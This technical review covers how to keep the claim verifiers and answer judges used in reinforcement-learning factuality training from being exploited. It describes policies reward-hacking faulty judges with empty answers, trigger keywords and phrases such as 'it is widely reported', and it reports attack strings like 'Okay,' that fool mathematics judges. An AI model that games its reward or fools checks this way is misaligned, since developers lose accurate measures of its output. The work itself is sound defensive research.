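1. Pause training and sample answers from the current policy.
2. Label the claims using a source other than the verifier.
3. Retrain the verifier on the new labels, mixed with older ones.
4. Measure both error rates on claims held back from retraining, then resume.

Hardening by search doesn't need the policy's output:

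1. Search for wording that makes the verifier accept false claims.
2. Add the successful wording to other false claims and label them all false.
3. Retrain the verifier on these examples and on true claims, so that it doesn't learn to reject everything.
4. Search again for wording that still works.

Adversarial training adds a critic, a second model that learns alongside the policy:

1. The policy writes an answer, and the critic picks out the claim it considers most likely to be false.
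2. A separate validator checks that claim.
3. The policy earns a reward if the claim passes, and the critic earns one if it fails.
4. Training updates both models, and the cycle repeats.

| Procedure | Source of the correct labels | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic refresh | People or a more trusted checker | Exploits that spread between refreshes |
| Hardening by search | Claims whose truth is already known | Misleading evidence, and wording the search didn't find |
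| Trained critic | The validator | The validator's own false supports |

### How often to refresh

Labelling a random sample of claims teaches the verifier little about an exploit until the exploit has spread. For example, the hypothetical verifier described earlier accepts any claim containing "it is widely reported". Assume that half of all claims are true, with or without the phrase, and that developers label 500 random claims at each refresh. When the phrase appears in 1% of claims, the sample contains about five examples of it, two or three of them false. When it appears in 20%, the sample contains about 100 examples, about 50 of them false. Developers could find the exploit earlier by labelling claims whose wording has become more common since the last refresh.

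After a successful verifier update, the reward again depends on whether the claims are true, but the policy may keep using the exploit. If every answer in a group contains a phrase that the old verifier rewarded and the new one ignores, the phrase doesn't affect the answers' relative rewards, so GRPO doesn't train the policy to use it less.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* used three rounds, each of which trained a process reward model on the current agent's attempts and then trained the agent against that model. The first round of agent training lasted 400 steps, by which time the success rate had levelled off. The labels were relatively easy to get because they were based on whether the attempts succeeded, but factual claims have no built-in test like this.

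Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained against one mathematics judge had settled on empty answers within about 170 steps, so a first refresh at step 400 would have come too late. They also describe the experiment in which Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty arithmetic checker with a trusted one. Using the trusted checker every ten steps reduced a plateau to a delay, but preventing collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the policy kept writing the rewarded keyword. The faulty checker was never corrected, so a refresh that fixed the fault might not need to be as frequent.

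### Learning from the verifier's own verdicts

Using the verifier's verdicts as the new labels would make a refresh much cheaper, but it can entrench mistakes. In the example above, the verifier accepts all 100 claims that contain the phrase, including the 50 false ones. Retraining on those verdicts would give it 100 examples with the phrase labeled "true" and none labeled "false." The proof by Moya and colleagues implies that no other way of using the same records can guarantee a correction.

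*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a similar danger outside language models. Its agents learn a reward model from a reward signal that they can exploit, and a gate filters the experiences they learn from. Without the gate, a reward model that kept learning "would simply fit the hacking bonus", so the paper's comparison without the gate used a frozen reward model. This worked where the model had already captured the true reward, but led to reward hacking where it had not. Similarly, a frozen verifier can't learn new mistakes during training, but it keeps the ones it already has.

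In language models, the closest evidence comes from methods in which the policy supplies its own reward. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy's most common answer served as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Other experiments rewarded the policy's confidence in its answers. The policy exploited a frozen copy of the scoring model by around step 100, but it did not exploit a scorer that changed with it during the 150-step test. Longer runs in other studies collapsed even with a changing scorer, so updating without outside labels may only delay the failure.

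### A critic trained on biographies

*RLAC* (2025), short for "reinforcement learning with adversarial critic", is the closest of these experiments to factuality training with a claim verifier. The policy wrote biographies of 120 people for training and 50 others for testing. The policy and critic both started from the same model, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B.

In each round, the policy wrote ten biographies per person, each four or eight sentences long. The critic made four proposals for each biography, naming the sentence with the clearest error and stating the wrong claim in at most eight words. The validator first checked that the claim appeared in that sentence, so the critic could not earn a reward by inventing an error. It then checked the claim against Wikipedia with the claim-checking part of FActScore. Preference training (DPO) moved the policy towards biographies whose flagged claims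 passed, and it trained the critic to favour proposals that exposed errors.

The next table compares this method with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, and ArmoRM, a general reward model that scores the text without checking its claims. Precision is the FActScore percentage on the 50 test subjects.

| Policy and length | Untrained | ArmoRM | FactTune-FS | RLAC | Validator calls, FactTune-FS | Validator calls, RLAC |
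|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 sentences | 61.0 | 62.6 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 214,911 | 57,600 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8 sentences | 61.9 | 67.7 | 77.5 | 81.7 | 341,657 | 48,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 sentences | 69.6 | 65.4 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 168,735 | 38,400 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 sentences | 65.3 | 72.3 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 438,949 | 76,800 |

RLAC was 1.0 to 4.2 points more precise than FactTune-FS, which made 3.7 to 7.1 times as many validator calls. Some of the difference in precision may be chance, because there were only 50 test subjects, and in three of the four settings RLAC's biographies contained slightly fewer correct claims. The reduction in calls is more certain, because RLAC checks four proposals per biography rather than every claim, and an eight-sentence biography contains around 30 claims. The call counts don't include the computation needed to train and run the critic, which is as large as the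 policy.

### Whether the critic has to keep learning

*RLAC* also tested a critic that did not change and a validator that gave random verdicts. These results are for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B.

| Condition | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9 |
| Random validator verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7 |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5 |
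| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7 |

The fixed critic produced slightly higher precision than the trained one, but training the critic increased coverage. On average, it added 3.8 correct claims and 1.1 incorrect ones per biography. About 78% of the additional claims were therefore correct, a little below the precision of the rest. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the harm of a false claim compares with the value of a true one.

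There is better evidence that the fixed critic stopped being useful. Before long, about 81% of the claims it flagged were correct, compared with about 60% for the trained critic by round 16. If these figures come from runs like those in the table, where 82.5% of all claims were correct, the fixed critic did about as well as picking claims at random, and the trained critic found errors about twice as often as random picking would.

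The "noisy validator" condition used completely random verdicts, which have a J of zero. Precision fell by 1.2 points, about what one would expect from training with no useful signal. The experiment confirms that the validator matters but does not show how well the method works with a noisy validator that is usually right.

A validator with systematic errors could be worse, because the critic learns to do what the validator rewards. If FActScore accepts a certain kind of false claim, the critic gets no reward for flagging it and learns to flag other claims instead. The policy can then write such claims without penalty. The same FActScore component judged claims in both training and evaluation, so the reported precision would count these false claims as correct.

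False refutes create the opposite problem. Suppose a biography has 20 true claims and 5 false ones, and the validator has the error rates that the audit by Amatya and colleagues suggested for VeriScore. It would reject about 5.4 of the true claims and 4.8 of the false ones. More than half of the claims that could earn the critic a reward would be true, and the policy would learn to leave them out. A validator used this way needs a low false-refute rate because the critic searches for claims the validator will reject.

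In a parallel experiment on code, the critic proposed test cases that might break the policy's program. The share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Final accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, was 92.1% with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems. In this setting, there is good evidence that a fixed critic detects errors less often as training proceeds, but the effect on the finished policy looks small.

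### Hardening a judge with discovered attacks

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searches for weaknesses in judges that compare a mathematics answer with the correct one and reply "yes" or "no". It builds short strings from a language model's likely next words and keeps those that change a judge's "no" to "yes". A policy could plausibly write such strings during training, unlike the gibberish that many other attack methods produce.

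When the strings replaced the whole answer, at least one worked on more than 90% of the problems in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. For one judge, the word "Okay" followed by a comma worked on 50% to 87% of problems, depending on the dataset. Adding the strings to the end of a wrong solution is more realistic but was less effective. At least one string worked on 58.1% of problems for Omni-Judge, a specialised judge built on Llama 3, and on at most 23% for judges from the Qwen and Gemma families.

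Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 10,000 examples to harden a judge. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, labelled "yes". The rest were attack strings, ordinary wrong answers and wrong solutions containing attack strings, labelled "no". The labels needed no new human work because the dataset already contained the correct answers.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. Each of the ten runs per condition produced 8,000 answers. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers.

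| Result | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, mean | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Wrong answers accepted, median | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Accepted answers that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| All answers that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

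The medians describe a typical run better because a few runs dominate the means. In one GSM8K run, for example, the original judge accepted 5,629 wrong answers. Hardening still cut the median number of wrong acceptances by 76% to 80%. With ten runs per condition, this is unusually strong evidence for a remedy tested in reinforcement learning.

Across both datasets, 88% of the wrong answers the original judge accepted were empty. It accepted 11,594 empty answers, while the hardened judge accepted 74. A one-line rule rejecting empty text would have blocked this exploit without retraining the judge. Non-empty wrong acceptances fell less sharply, from about 1,600 to about 600. Encouragingly, hardening the judge on the discovered strings also blocked the empty answers, a different exploit that the policies had found on their own.

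A policy in training does not always exploit a judge that a search can fool. When the same small policy trained against the original Omni-Judge, it never wrote the strings that fooled that judge, and training did not collapse. A larger, 7-billion-parameter policy did exploit the original Qwen3-30B judge, but less, with 96 to 191 wrong acceptances in each of three runs. Replacing the judge with one that writes out its reasoning did not help. All five runs collapsed because the new judge filled in the missing answers to unfinished solutions and then approved them.

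### Attacks that still work after hardening

A second search with a different random seed found 3,954 new strings. The table gives the share of problems on which at least one string fooled the hardened judge, averaged over four datasets. "Balanced" means that training gave equal weight to nine types of attack.

| Hardened judge | Attacks held back from the first search | New attacks from the second search |
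|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.4% | 10.3% |
| Omni-Judge, balanced | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Omni-Judge, not balanced | 32.3% | 31.0% |

For the two Qwen judges, the failure rate on new attacks was about 18 to 24 times the rate on the first set. Some of the increase may come from testing more strings, which gives each problem more chances to fail. The new strings came from attacks on other models. When Li, Wu and Liu searched for strings using the hardened Qwen3-30B and Omni-Judge, they found none that worked. Testing a hardened judge only with attacks generated by that judge would therefore have made it look safer than it was.

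The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Without hardening, Omni-Judge failed on 30.4% of problems in the first set of held-back attacks. Hardening with ten strings that covered all nine types reduced this to 4.0%, but using the ten most effective strings raised it to 98.2%, and using fifty strings, mostly of two types, raised it to 99.9%. Five strings reduced failures to 1.3%, but the judge then rejected 16.5% of correct answers. Each result with hardening comes from a single fine-tuning run, so the exact values are uncertain, but hardening can clearly make a judge worse.

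Gupta and Joshi describe another method, which trains the judge on cut-off responses labelled incorrect. It reduced false acceptances of known attack phrases to 0.1%, but nobody had tested it in reinforcement learning.

Developers could adapt hardening to claim verification by adding phrases such as "according to official records" to claims already labeled false. The claims would still be false, so their labels would remain valid. This might protect against exploits based on wording, but it would not reveal a misleading web page or a gap in the evidence corpus. The hardening examples would also need to include true claims with the same phrases, or the verifier might learn to reject every claim that mentions official records.

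### Testing the verifier before training

Fuzzing, a standard method for testing software, feeds a program many altered inputs to find those it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applied fuzzing to checkers for mathematics answers, computer code and tool calls, which are the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. The method runs each altered answer through a faulty checker and a stricter one. Any answer that only the faulty checker accepts points to a bug. After each repair, developers repeat the test with new alterations.

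The faulty checkers accepted 83.2% of wrong mathematics answers, 86.9% of wrong tool calls and 55.7% of wrong programs, while the strict checkers accepted none. Requiring a marked final answer reduced false acceptances in mathematics to 23.3%. In 94 of 100 trials, a search took at most two queries to find a wrong answer that the mathematics checker accepted.

These results show that the method can find planted bugs, but not how many bugs real checkers contain. The strict checkers reject the planted bugs by design, and a score of zero covers only the cases tested. A smaller test with existing open-source software is more informative. One mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the correct number without giving it as a marked final answer. A stricter checker accepted none, but the share of answers it could read fell from 90% to 76%. A third tool accepted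 none of 80 wrong tool calls because it could not read any of them. Similarly, a claim verifier that finds no evidence for anything would have a false-support rate of zero.

Fuzzing needs the least compute of the methods here, since the experiments used no graphics processors and involved no language model training. Claim verifiers have no strict version to compare against, but developers can construct cases with known answers. They can change a date in a supported claim and check that the verdict changes, or reword the claim and check that it doesn't. They can also remove the relevant passage and check whether the verifier still marks the claim as supported. Before training, these tests find only the errors that developers thought to look for. Repeating them during training with the policy's own claims would catch some of the others.

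### The effect of changing the reward

A common objection to updating the verifier is that it changes the reward while the policy is still learning. This affects GRPO less than PPO. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so a stricter verifier that lowers every reward equally has no effect, provided that the same version scores the whole group. PPO's value network has learned to predict the old version's rewards and needs time to adjust.

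The update causes more trouble when it changes which answers score highest. A verifier might learn to reject one exploit, then forget how while learning to reject the next, which would let the policy return to the first. Keeping old examples in the retraining set should reduce this risk. A poorly trained critic can also do temporary harm. In *RLAC*, precision first fell from 65.3% to 64.1%, because the critic was still proposing minor or nonexistent errors, and then rose to 88.9%. The drop was small, but this result comes from one setting and does not show how safe larger or more frequent changes would be.

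Updating the verifier also makes the training curve harder to interpret, because the reward may fall when the verifier becomes stricter or when the policy becomes worse. Scoring the same stored answers with the old and new verifiers shows how much of the change comes from the verifier. The reference check should stay fixed, because retraining it on the same labels could cause it to make the same new mistakes as the verifier.

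### Labels, compute and engineering

The cost of a periodic refresh depends mainly on its labels. Chen and colleagues cite $4 per answer, so labelling 100 answers for each refresh would cost $400. Their published run lasted about 4,000 steps, so refreshing every 400 steps would cost about $4,000 in labels, and every 50 steps about $32,000. An automatic checker would be cheaper, but the verifier would be trained on its errors.

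Retraining a verifier also takes more memory than running one. Updating all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model with standard methods needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes. That would fill at least 14 Nvidia H100 processors with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory for the text. Updating a small set of added weights, as Li, Wu and Liu did, needs far less. With a trained critic, the system has to run and update a second model throughout training.

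Updating the verifier involves storing every version and recording which one produced each reward. Systems that reuse saved verdicts, as *Baichuan-M3* does, also have to discard or recheck them after an update. Otherwise, the policy can keep receiving rewards for claims that the new verifier would reject. Before using each new version, developers should test it on a fixed set of labelled claims and return to the previous version if either error rate has become much worse. Skipping this test is risky, since hardened versions of Omni-Judge have failed on nearly every problem.

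## Human spot checks during training

Developers can use a stored set of labelled claims to test whether a new verifier is worse than the old one, but someone has to read the policy's current output to find out what it has started to write since the set was labelled. People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer, so developers have to decide how many answers to check, which ones, and what to do with the verdicts.

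Human verdicts can be used to trigger a stop to the run, to help estimate the verifier's error rates, to retrain the verifier, or to replace the verifier's verdicts as rewards. The table shows how many checks each use takes. The prices assume $4 per answer, which *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reported as the cost of checking one short biography. The reward rows use the size of the training run by Chen and colleagues, which had 3,920 questions with four answers each.

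| Use | Answers to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a fault in 2% of answers | 149 per checkpoint | $600 |
| Estimate of both error rates | 40 to 200 per measurement | $150 to $800 |
| Labels for retraining | 100 or more per refresh | $400 or more |
| Reward for a tenth of answers | 1,568 per run | $6,300 |
| Reward for half of answers | 7,840 per run | $31,000 |
| Reward for all answers | 15,680 per run | $63,000 |

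### Checks for an alarm

If 2% of answers contain a fault, a random sample of n answers misses it with probability 0.98ⁿ. That probability falls below 5% at n = 149. Rarer faults need proportionally larger samples.

| Share of answers with the fault | Checks for a 95% chance of at least one case | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $116 |
| 5% | 59 | $236 |
| 2% | 149 | $596 |
| 1% | 299 | $1,196 |
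| 0.1% | 2,995 | $11,980 |

These numbers hold only if the checker recognises the fault on sight. If checkers overlook it one time in five, finding a 2% fault takes 186 checks. A single case of an exploit may also look like an ordinary mistake, but the exploit is easier to recognise when one person reads many answers together, because the same odd phrase recurs. Gupta and Joshi report a similar effect for a language model that looked for reward hacking in code. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it compared ten attempts, although it still did poorly on hacks that changed the meaning of the code.

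Every verifier accepts some false claims, so finding one is not enough reason to stop a run. An alarm has to detect an increase in the rate of false acceptances. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, 3% of the claims VeriScore had accepted were false. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 3% to 6%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, people have to check about 260 accepted claims. If they do this at ten checkpoints, the risk of at least one false alarm during the run grows to 40%. Keeping that risk near 5% raises the number to about 450 claims per checkpoint.

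The claims people check should come from answers to different questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a mathematics checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, though part of this correlation may be due to the questions' difficulty. At that correlation, checking eight answers gives about as much information as checking 1.7 independent ones.

### Checks for an estimate

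Spot checks need enough false claims to estimate the verifier's false-support rate and enough true claims to estimate its false-refute rate. Suppose the verifier accepts about 4% of false claims and rejects about 27% of true ones, as the audit of VeriScore suggested. Measuring the 4% to within 2 percentage points requires about 370 false claims, and measuring the 27% to within 5 points requires about 300 true ones.

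If each answer has ten claims of each kind and the verifier's errors are independent, 37 answers are enough. A correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same answer raises this to 70 answers, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 200. Measuring the signal strength J to within 10% took about 180 answers in the earlier example, even with independent errors.

Checking equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims can leave one of the two error rates almost unknown. *Inside-Out* (2025) audited a language model that judged whether short answers matched the known ones. For one type of question, people checked 135 of the 2,887 answers that the judge had accepted without an exact match, and 135 of the 311,324 it had rejected. About 4.5% of the checked acceptances were wrong, which gave an estimate of 130 wrong acceptances in the full group. The checked rejections contained no mistakes, so the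 estimate for all the rejections was zero.

A sample of 135 with no mistakes is compatible with an error rate of up to 2.2%. In a group of 311,324, that would be about 6,800 correct answers, more than twice the number the judge accepted in the other group. The audit therefore gives a good estimate of how far to trust an acceptance but a poor estimate of how many correct answers the judge missed.

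### What a human check costs

Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check short biographies against Wikipedia, which cost $4 per biography. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model that wrote them, so each claim cost 10 to 15 cents to check. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) paid freelancers with fact-checking experience $2 for a paragraph of about 21 claims, or just under 10 cents per claim.

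Both prices are at least two years old and are for subjects that anyone can look up. At those hourly rates, $4 pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work. A specialist at $100 an hour would charge $16 to $27 for the same time, and medical or legal claims might take longer.

Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. Checking 149 answers takes 24 to 40 hours of work, so five people would need about a day. In an eight-hour day, training would run for 25 steps with the FActScore reward and 136 with KLCF, at the speeds Li and colleagues recorded. If training continues during the checks, the team needs saved checkpoints to return to in case the checks find a problem. If the reward includes human verdicts, training has to wait for them.

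### Correcting an average with a small sample

A small sample of human verdicts can correct the average of a much larger set of automatic ones. This method is called prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. Recent papers on using language models as judges cite it, including *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

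Let V be the verifier's verdict on a claim and H the human one, each 1 for true and 0 for false. The estimated share of true claims is

average of V over all claims + average of (H − V) over the checked claims.

Suppose the policy writes 20,000 claims at a checkpoint and the verifier accepts 70% of them. People check 500 of the claims at random, including 340 that the verifier accepted. They find that 60 of the accepted claims are false and 20 of the rejected ones are true. The correction is (20 − 60)/500, or −8 percentage points, so the estimated share of true claims is 62%.

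The estimate from the human verdicts alone would be 60%, or 300 true claims out of 500. The combined estimate is higher because the sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of accepted claims than the full set. It is also more precise, with a 95% margin of error of 3.5 points instead of 4.3. Getting the same margin from human checks alone would require checking about 750 claims. If people and the verifier disagreed on only 4% of claims, the combined estimate's margin would shrink to about 1.9 points.

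The estimate is right on average whatever errors the verifier makes, provided that the human checks are correct and the sample is random. If the policy learns to exploit the verifier, the sample contains more wrongly accepted claims and the correction grows. Plotting the corrected average next to the training reward would therefore show overoptimisation that the verifier's average alone would not show. With a very poor verifier, the basic formula can be less precise than the human sample alone. A later version, PPI++, gives the verifier's verdicts less weight in such cases.

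### Why a reward is harder to correct

The −8-point correction applies to the average and does not show which claims are false. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average, taking 8 points off every answer's reward would have no effect on training. A useful correction has to change some answers' rewards more than others.

One way to do this applies the same idea to individual answers. Let V and H now be verdicts on whole answers, and suppose people check a random share m of them. An unchecked answer keeps the reward V, and a checked one receives

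V + (H − V)/m.

With m at 10%, a wrongly accepted answer earns 1 with 90% probability and 1 − 10 = −9 with 10% probability. Its average reward is zero, which is correct for a wrong answer. But the standard deviation is 3, while the difference in average reward between a right and a wrong answer is only 1. With m at 2%, the occasional negative reward is −49 and the standard deviation is 7.

Such noise nearly disappears in an average over 10,000 answers, but a GRPO group may have only four. Suppose the verifier gives four answers the rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, and a check lowers the reward of one accepted answer to −9. The group's average is then −1.75. The answer that the verifier rejected is above this average, so it has a positive advantage and training makes it more likely. These errors cancel out over a long run, but the policy may need very small updates so that individual errors don't damage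 it along the way.

The simpler method is to use H as the reward for checked answers and V for the rest. This adds little noise, but it only partly removes the reward for an exploit. Consider rewards for single claims and a phrase that always gets a false claim past the verifier. The claim earns 1 − m on average. An ordinary true claim, which the verifier rejects with probability r, earns 1 − r(1 − m). The true claim earns more once m exceeds

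r/(1 + r).

This means checking 9% of the answers when r = 10% and 21% when r = 27%. Checking 21% would cost about $13,000 for a run the size of Chen and colleagues'.

Above this threshold, the policy gains more from an ordinary true claim than from a false one with the phrase. Training still favors adding the phrase to every claim, true or false, because the phrase never lowers the reward and helps whenever no human checks the claim. Human verdicts at this rate can therefore keep the policy learning to write true claims while it continues to use the phrase.

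### Trusted verdicts in part of the run

The closest controlled evidence shows the same pattern. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty arithmetic checker with an exact one. Using the exact checker every ten steps was enough to counter the errors that had only stalled progress, but preventing the collapse caused by the keyword "python" required using it every two steps.

In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, and the faulty checker's false-support rate still rose to 100%. The models learned to combine the trigger with correct working. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty checker gave every answer full reward, so the policy could learn only from the steps with exact rewards. If human checks worked this way, people would do all the useful scoring, and the developers would still be paying for the verifier.

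The exact checker was a program that added decimal numbers instantly, without mistakes and at almost no cost. Each training step scored 256 answers, so over 500 steps the program supplied 12,800 verdicts when used every ten steps and 64,000 when used every two. At $4 each, the same numbers of human checks would cost about $51,000 and $256,000. Factuality training may need fewer checks, because one exploited verdict changes a long answer's reward less, but nobody has measured this.

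Another result in the same study suggests spreading the trusted verdicts across all training steps. In the variation described earlier, the faulty checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% or 50% of the time. If acceptance was random for each answer, this is equivalent to an exact checker judging a random 20% or 50% of answers. The 20% share prevented a complete collapse, and the 50% share kept the policy from exploiting the keyword at all.

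The two-step schedule also used exact verdicts for half of the answers, so their arrangement may matter as well as their number. One possible reason is that scattered verdicts create differences within a group even when every answer contains the keyword. Egashira and colleagues did not set out to compare the two arrangements, so this needs a direct test. Scattered checks would be harder to organise, because every training step would have to wait for people.

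### Random and targeted checks

Developers could get more from a fixed number of checks by checking the answers where a human verdict would change training most. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They had their policy answer each question eight times and used its most common answer as the answer key. For 20% of the questions, they used the correct answer from the dataset instead.

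They measured the value of a correct label by how much it would change the eight advantages. Suppose five of the eight answers agree on a wrong result, so the guessed label rewards those five. If the other three are all correct, the true label reverses every advantage, and the distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.7, the maximum. If only one of the three is correct, the distance is 4.9. If none is correct, the true label gives every answer the same reward, and the distance is 2.8. When the most common answer is right, the true label leaves the advantages unchanged, so the distance is zero.

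Calculating this distance requires the label, so Wang and colleagues trained two small networks to predict it from the answers' lengths, how much the answers agree, and the policy's internal activations. Their method, CARE, keeps the guesses that seem reliable. Among the remaining questions, it requests labels for those with the largest predicted distance and drops the rest. The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

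| Labels during training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| 20%, random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 26.2 |
| 20%, most varied answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 25.5 |
| 20%, largest true distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 27.6 |
| 20%, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 30.1 |
| 100% | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.1 |

Labelling a randomly chosen fifth of the questions worked no better than labelling none, and training still collapsed. Choosing the questions with the most varied answers did not help either. CARE kept training stable and recovered much of the benefit of labelling every question, but took about 8% longer to train than random selection.

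Targeting explains only part of CARE's advantage, because CARE also removed questions with unreliable guesses, while the random method kept them. Random selection did better when Wang and colleagues left out the guesses and trained only on questions with purchased labels. Targeting still seems to matter, since replacing CARE's second network with a random choice lowered accuracy. But knowing the true distance did not help the smallest model until the unreliable guesses were removed.

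The labels in this study were answer keys and the errors came from majority votes, so the 20% figure does not carry over to claim verification. Still, a few correct labels may not outweigh many wrong ones. Developers who discover an exploit could therefore give no reward signal to unchecked answers that contain it, instead of relying on human verdicts to balance the false rewards.

Choosing answers by verifier disagreement takes fewer resources, but it cannot find errors the verifiers share. The evidence for other errors is also discouraging. Afrin and Shihab cite Gleave and Irving, who studied reward models for language and found that choosing examples by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

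Changes in the policy's writing may be a better guide to which answers to check. Suppose a fault affects 2% of all answers, all of them among the 10% whose wording has become more common since the last checkpoint. The fault then affects 20% of that group, so checking 14 answers from it is enough for a 95% chance of finding the fault, compared with 149 answers chosen at random from the full set. Checking only this group will miss any fault that occurs entirely outside it.

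Targeted checks also distort estimates unless developers correct for the selection. If they check suspicious answers ten times as often as others, each suspicious answer should count a tenth as much in the average. The estimate cannot cover answers that had no chance of being selected. Developers can sensibly draw most of the sample at random, to make the estimate and find unexpected faults, and choose the rest from answers that look suspicious.

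### How often human checkers are wrong

All these calculations treat the human verdict as the truth, but human labelers sometimes disagree. Min and colleagues had two freelancers label the same tenth of the biographies in their study. The two agreed on 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from Perplexity AI, which searches the web. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, agreement ranged from 74.4% to 85.3%, depending on the model.

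If two people make independent mistakes at the same rate, 90% agreement means that each is wrong about 5% of the time. This calculation gives error rates of about 2% to 6% for the first study and 8% to 15% for the second. The true rates are higher if both people tend to make the same mistakes. The second group spent roughly 9 to 14 seconds per claim, whereas the first study paid for about 20 seconds. Working faster may explain some of the difference in error rates, but the tasks also differed.

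Min and colleagues also examined 30 Perplexity AI claims that their freelancers had labelled as unsupported. Three of the labels were wrong. In one case, Wikipedia's page on the newspaper *Românul* confirmed that Zamfir Arbore had worked there, but his own page did not. Another five claims were too subjective to settle. The error rate was 10%, but with only 30 claims, the true rate could be anywhere between 2% and 27%.

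When the verifier rarely accepts false claims, even a low human error rate can greatly inflate the measured rate of wrong acceptances. Suppose the verifier accepts 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true and 50 are false, and human reviewers misjudge 5% of each kind. They will flag 47 or 48 of the false claims and about as many true ones. The measured rate of wrong acceptances is then 9.5%, nearly twice the actual 5%. A second person could review just the 95 flagged claims. If this person has the same error rate and makes mistakes independently of the first reviewers, only two or three true claims will remain flagged.

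Human checkers' errors are least likely to be independent when the evidence is hard to find. Two people who read only Arbore's own page would both reject the true claim about him. People may also share errors with the verifier. If the verifier and the human checkers all rely on Wikipedia, neither will catch a mistake there, and the human check will appear to confirm the verifier. Checkers should therefore be free to use other sources, even though this takes longer.

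Human errors do more harm when the verdicts become rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The error rates implied by *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* correspond to 85% to 92% accuracy, between the two groups. Careful work does not guarantee accuracy either. According to the same survey, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on steps in mathematical solutions, are wrong.

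A policy rewarded by people could also learn what people wrongly accept, such as confident wording or details that take too long to look up. Keeping human verdicts out of the reward removes the direct incentive, but a policy trained to convince one judge may also convince others. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges also fooled the stronger model that served as the reference, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test. That reference was a language model, and a person who looks up each claim should be harder to fool than one who only reads the answer. To test this, developers can mix claims with known answers into the checks, including false claims in the policy's current style, and measure how many of the false claims people accept.
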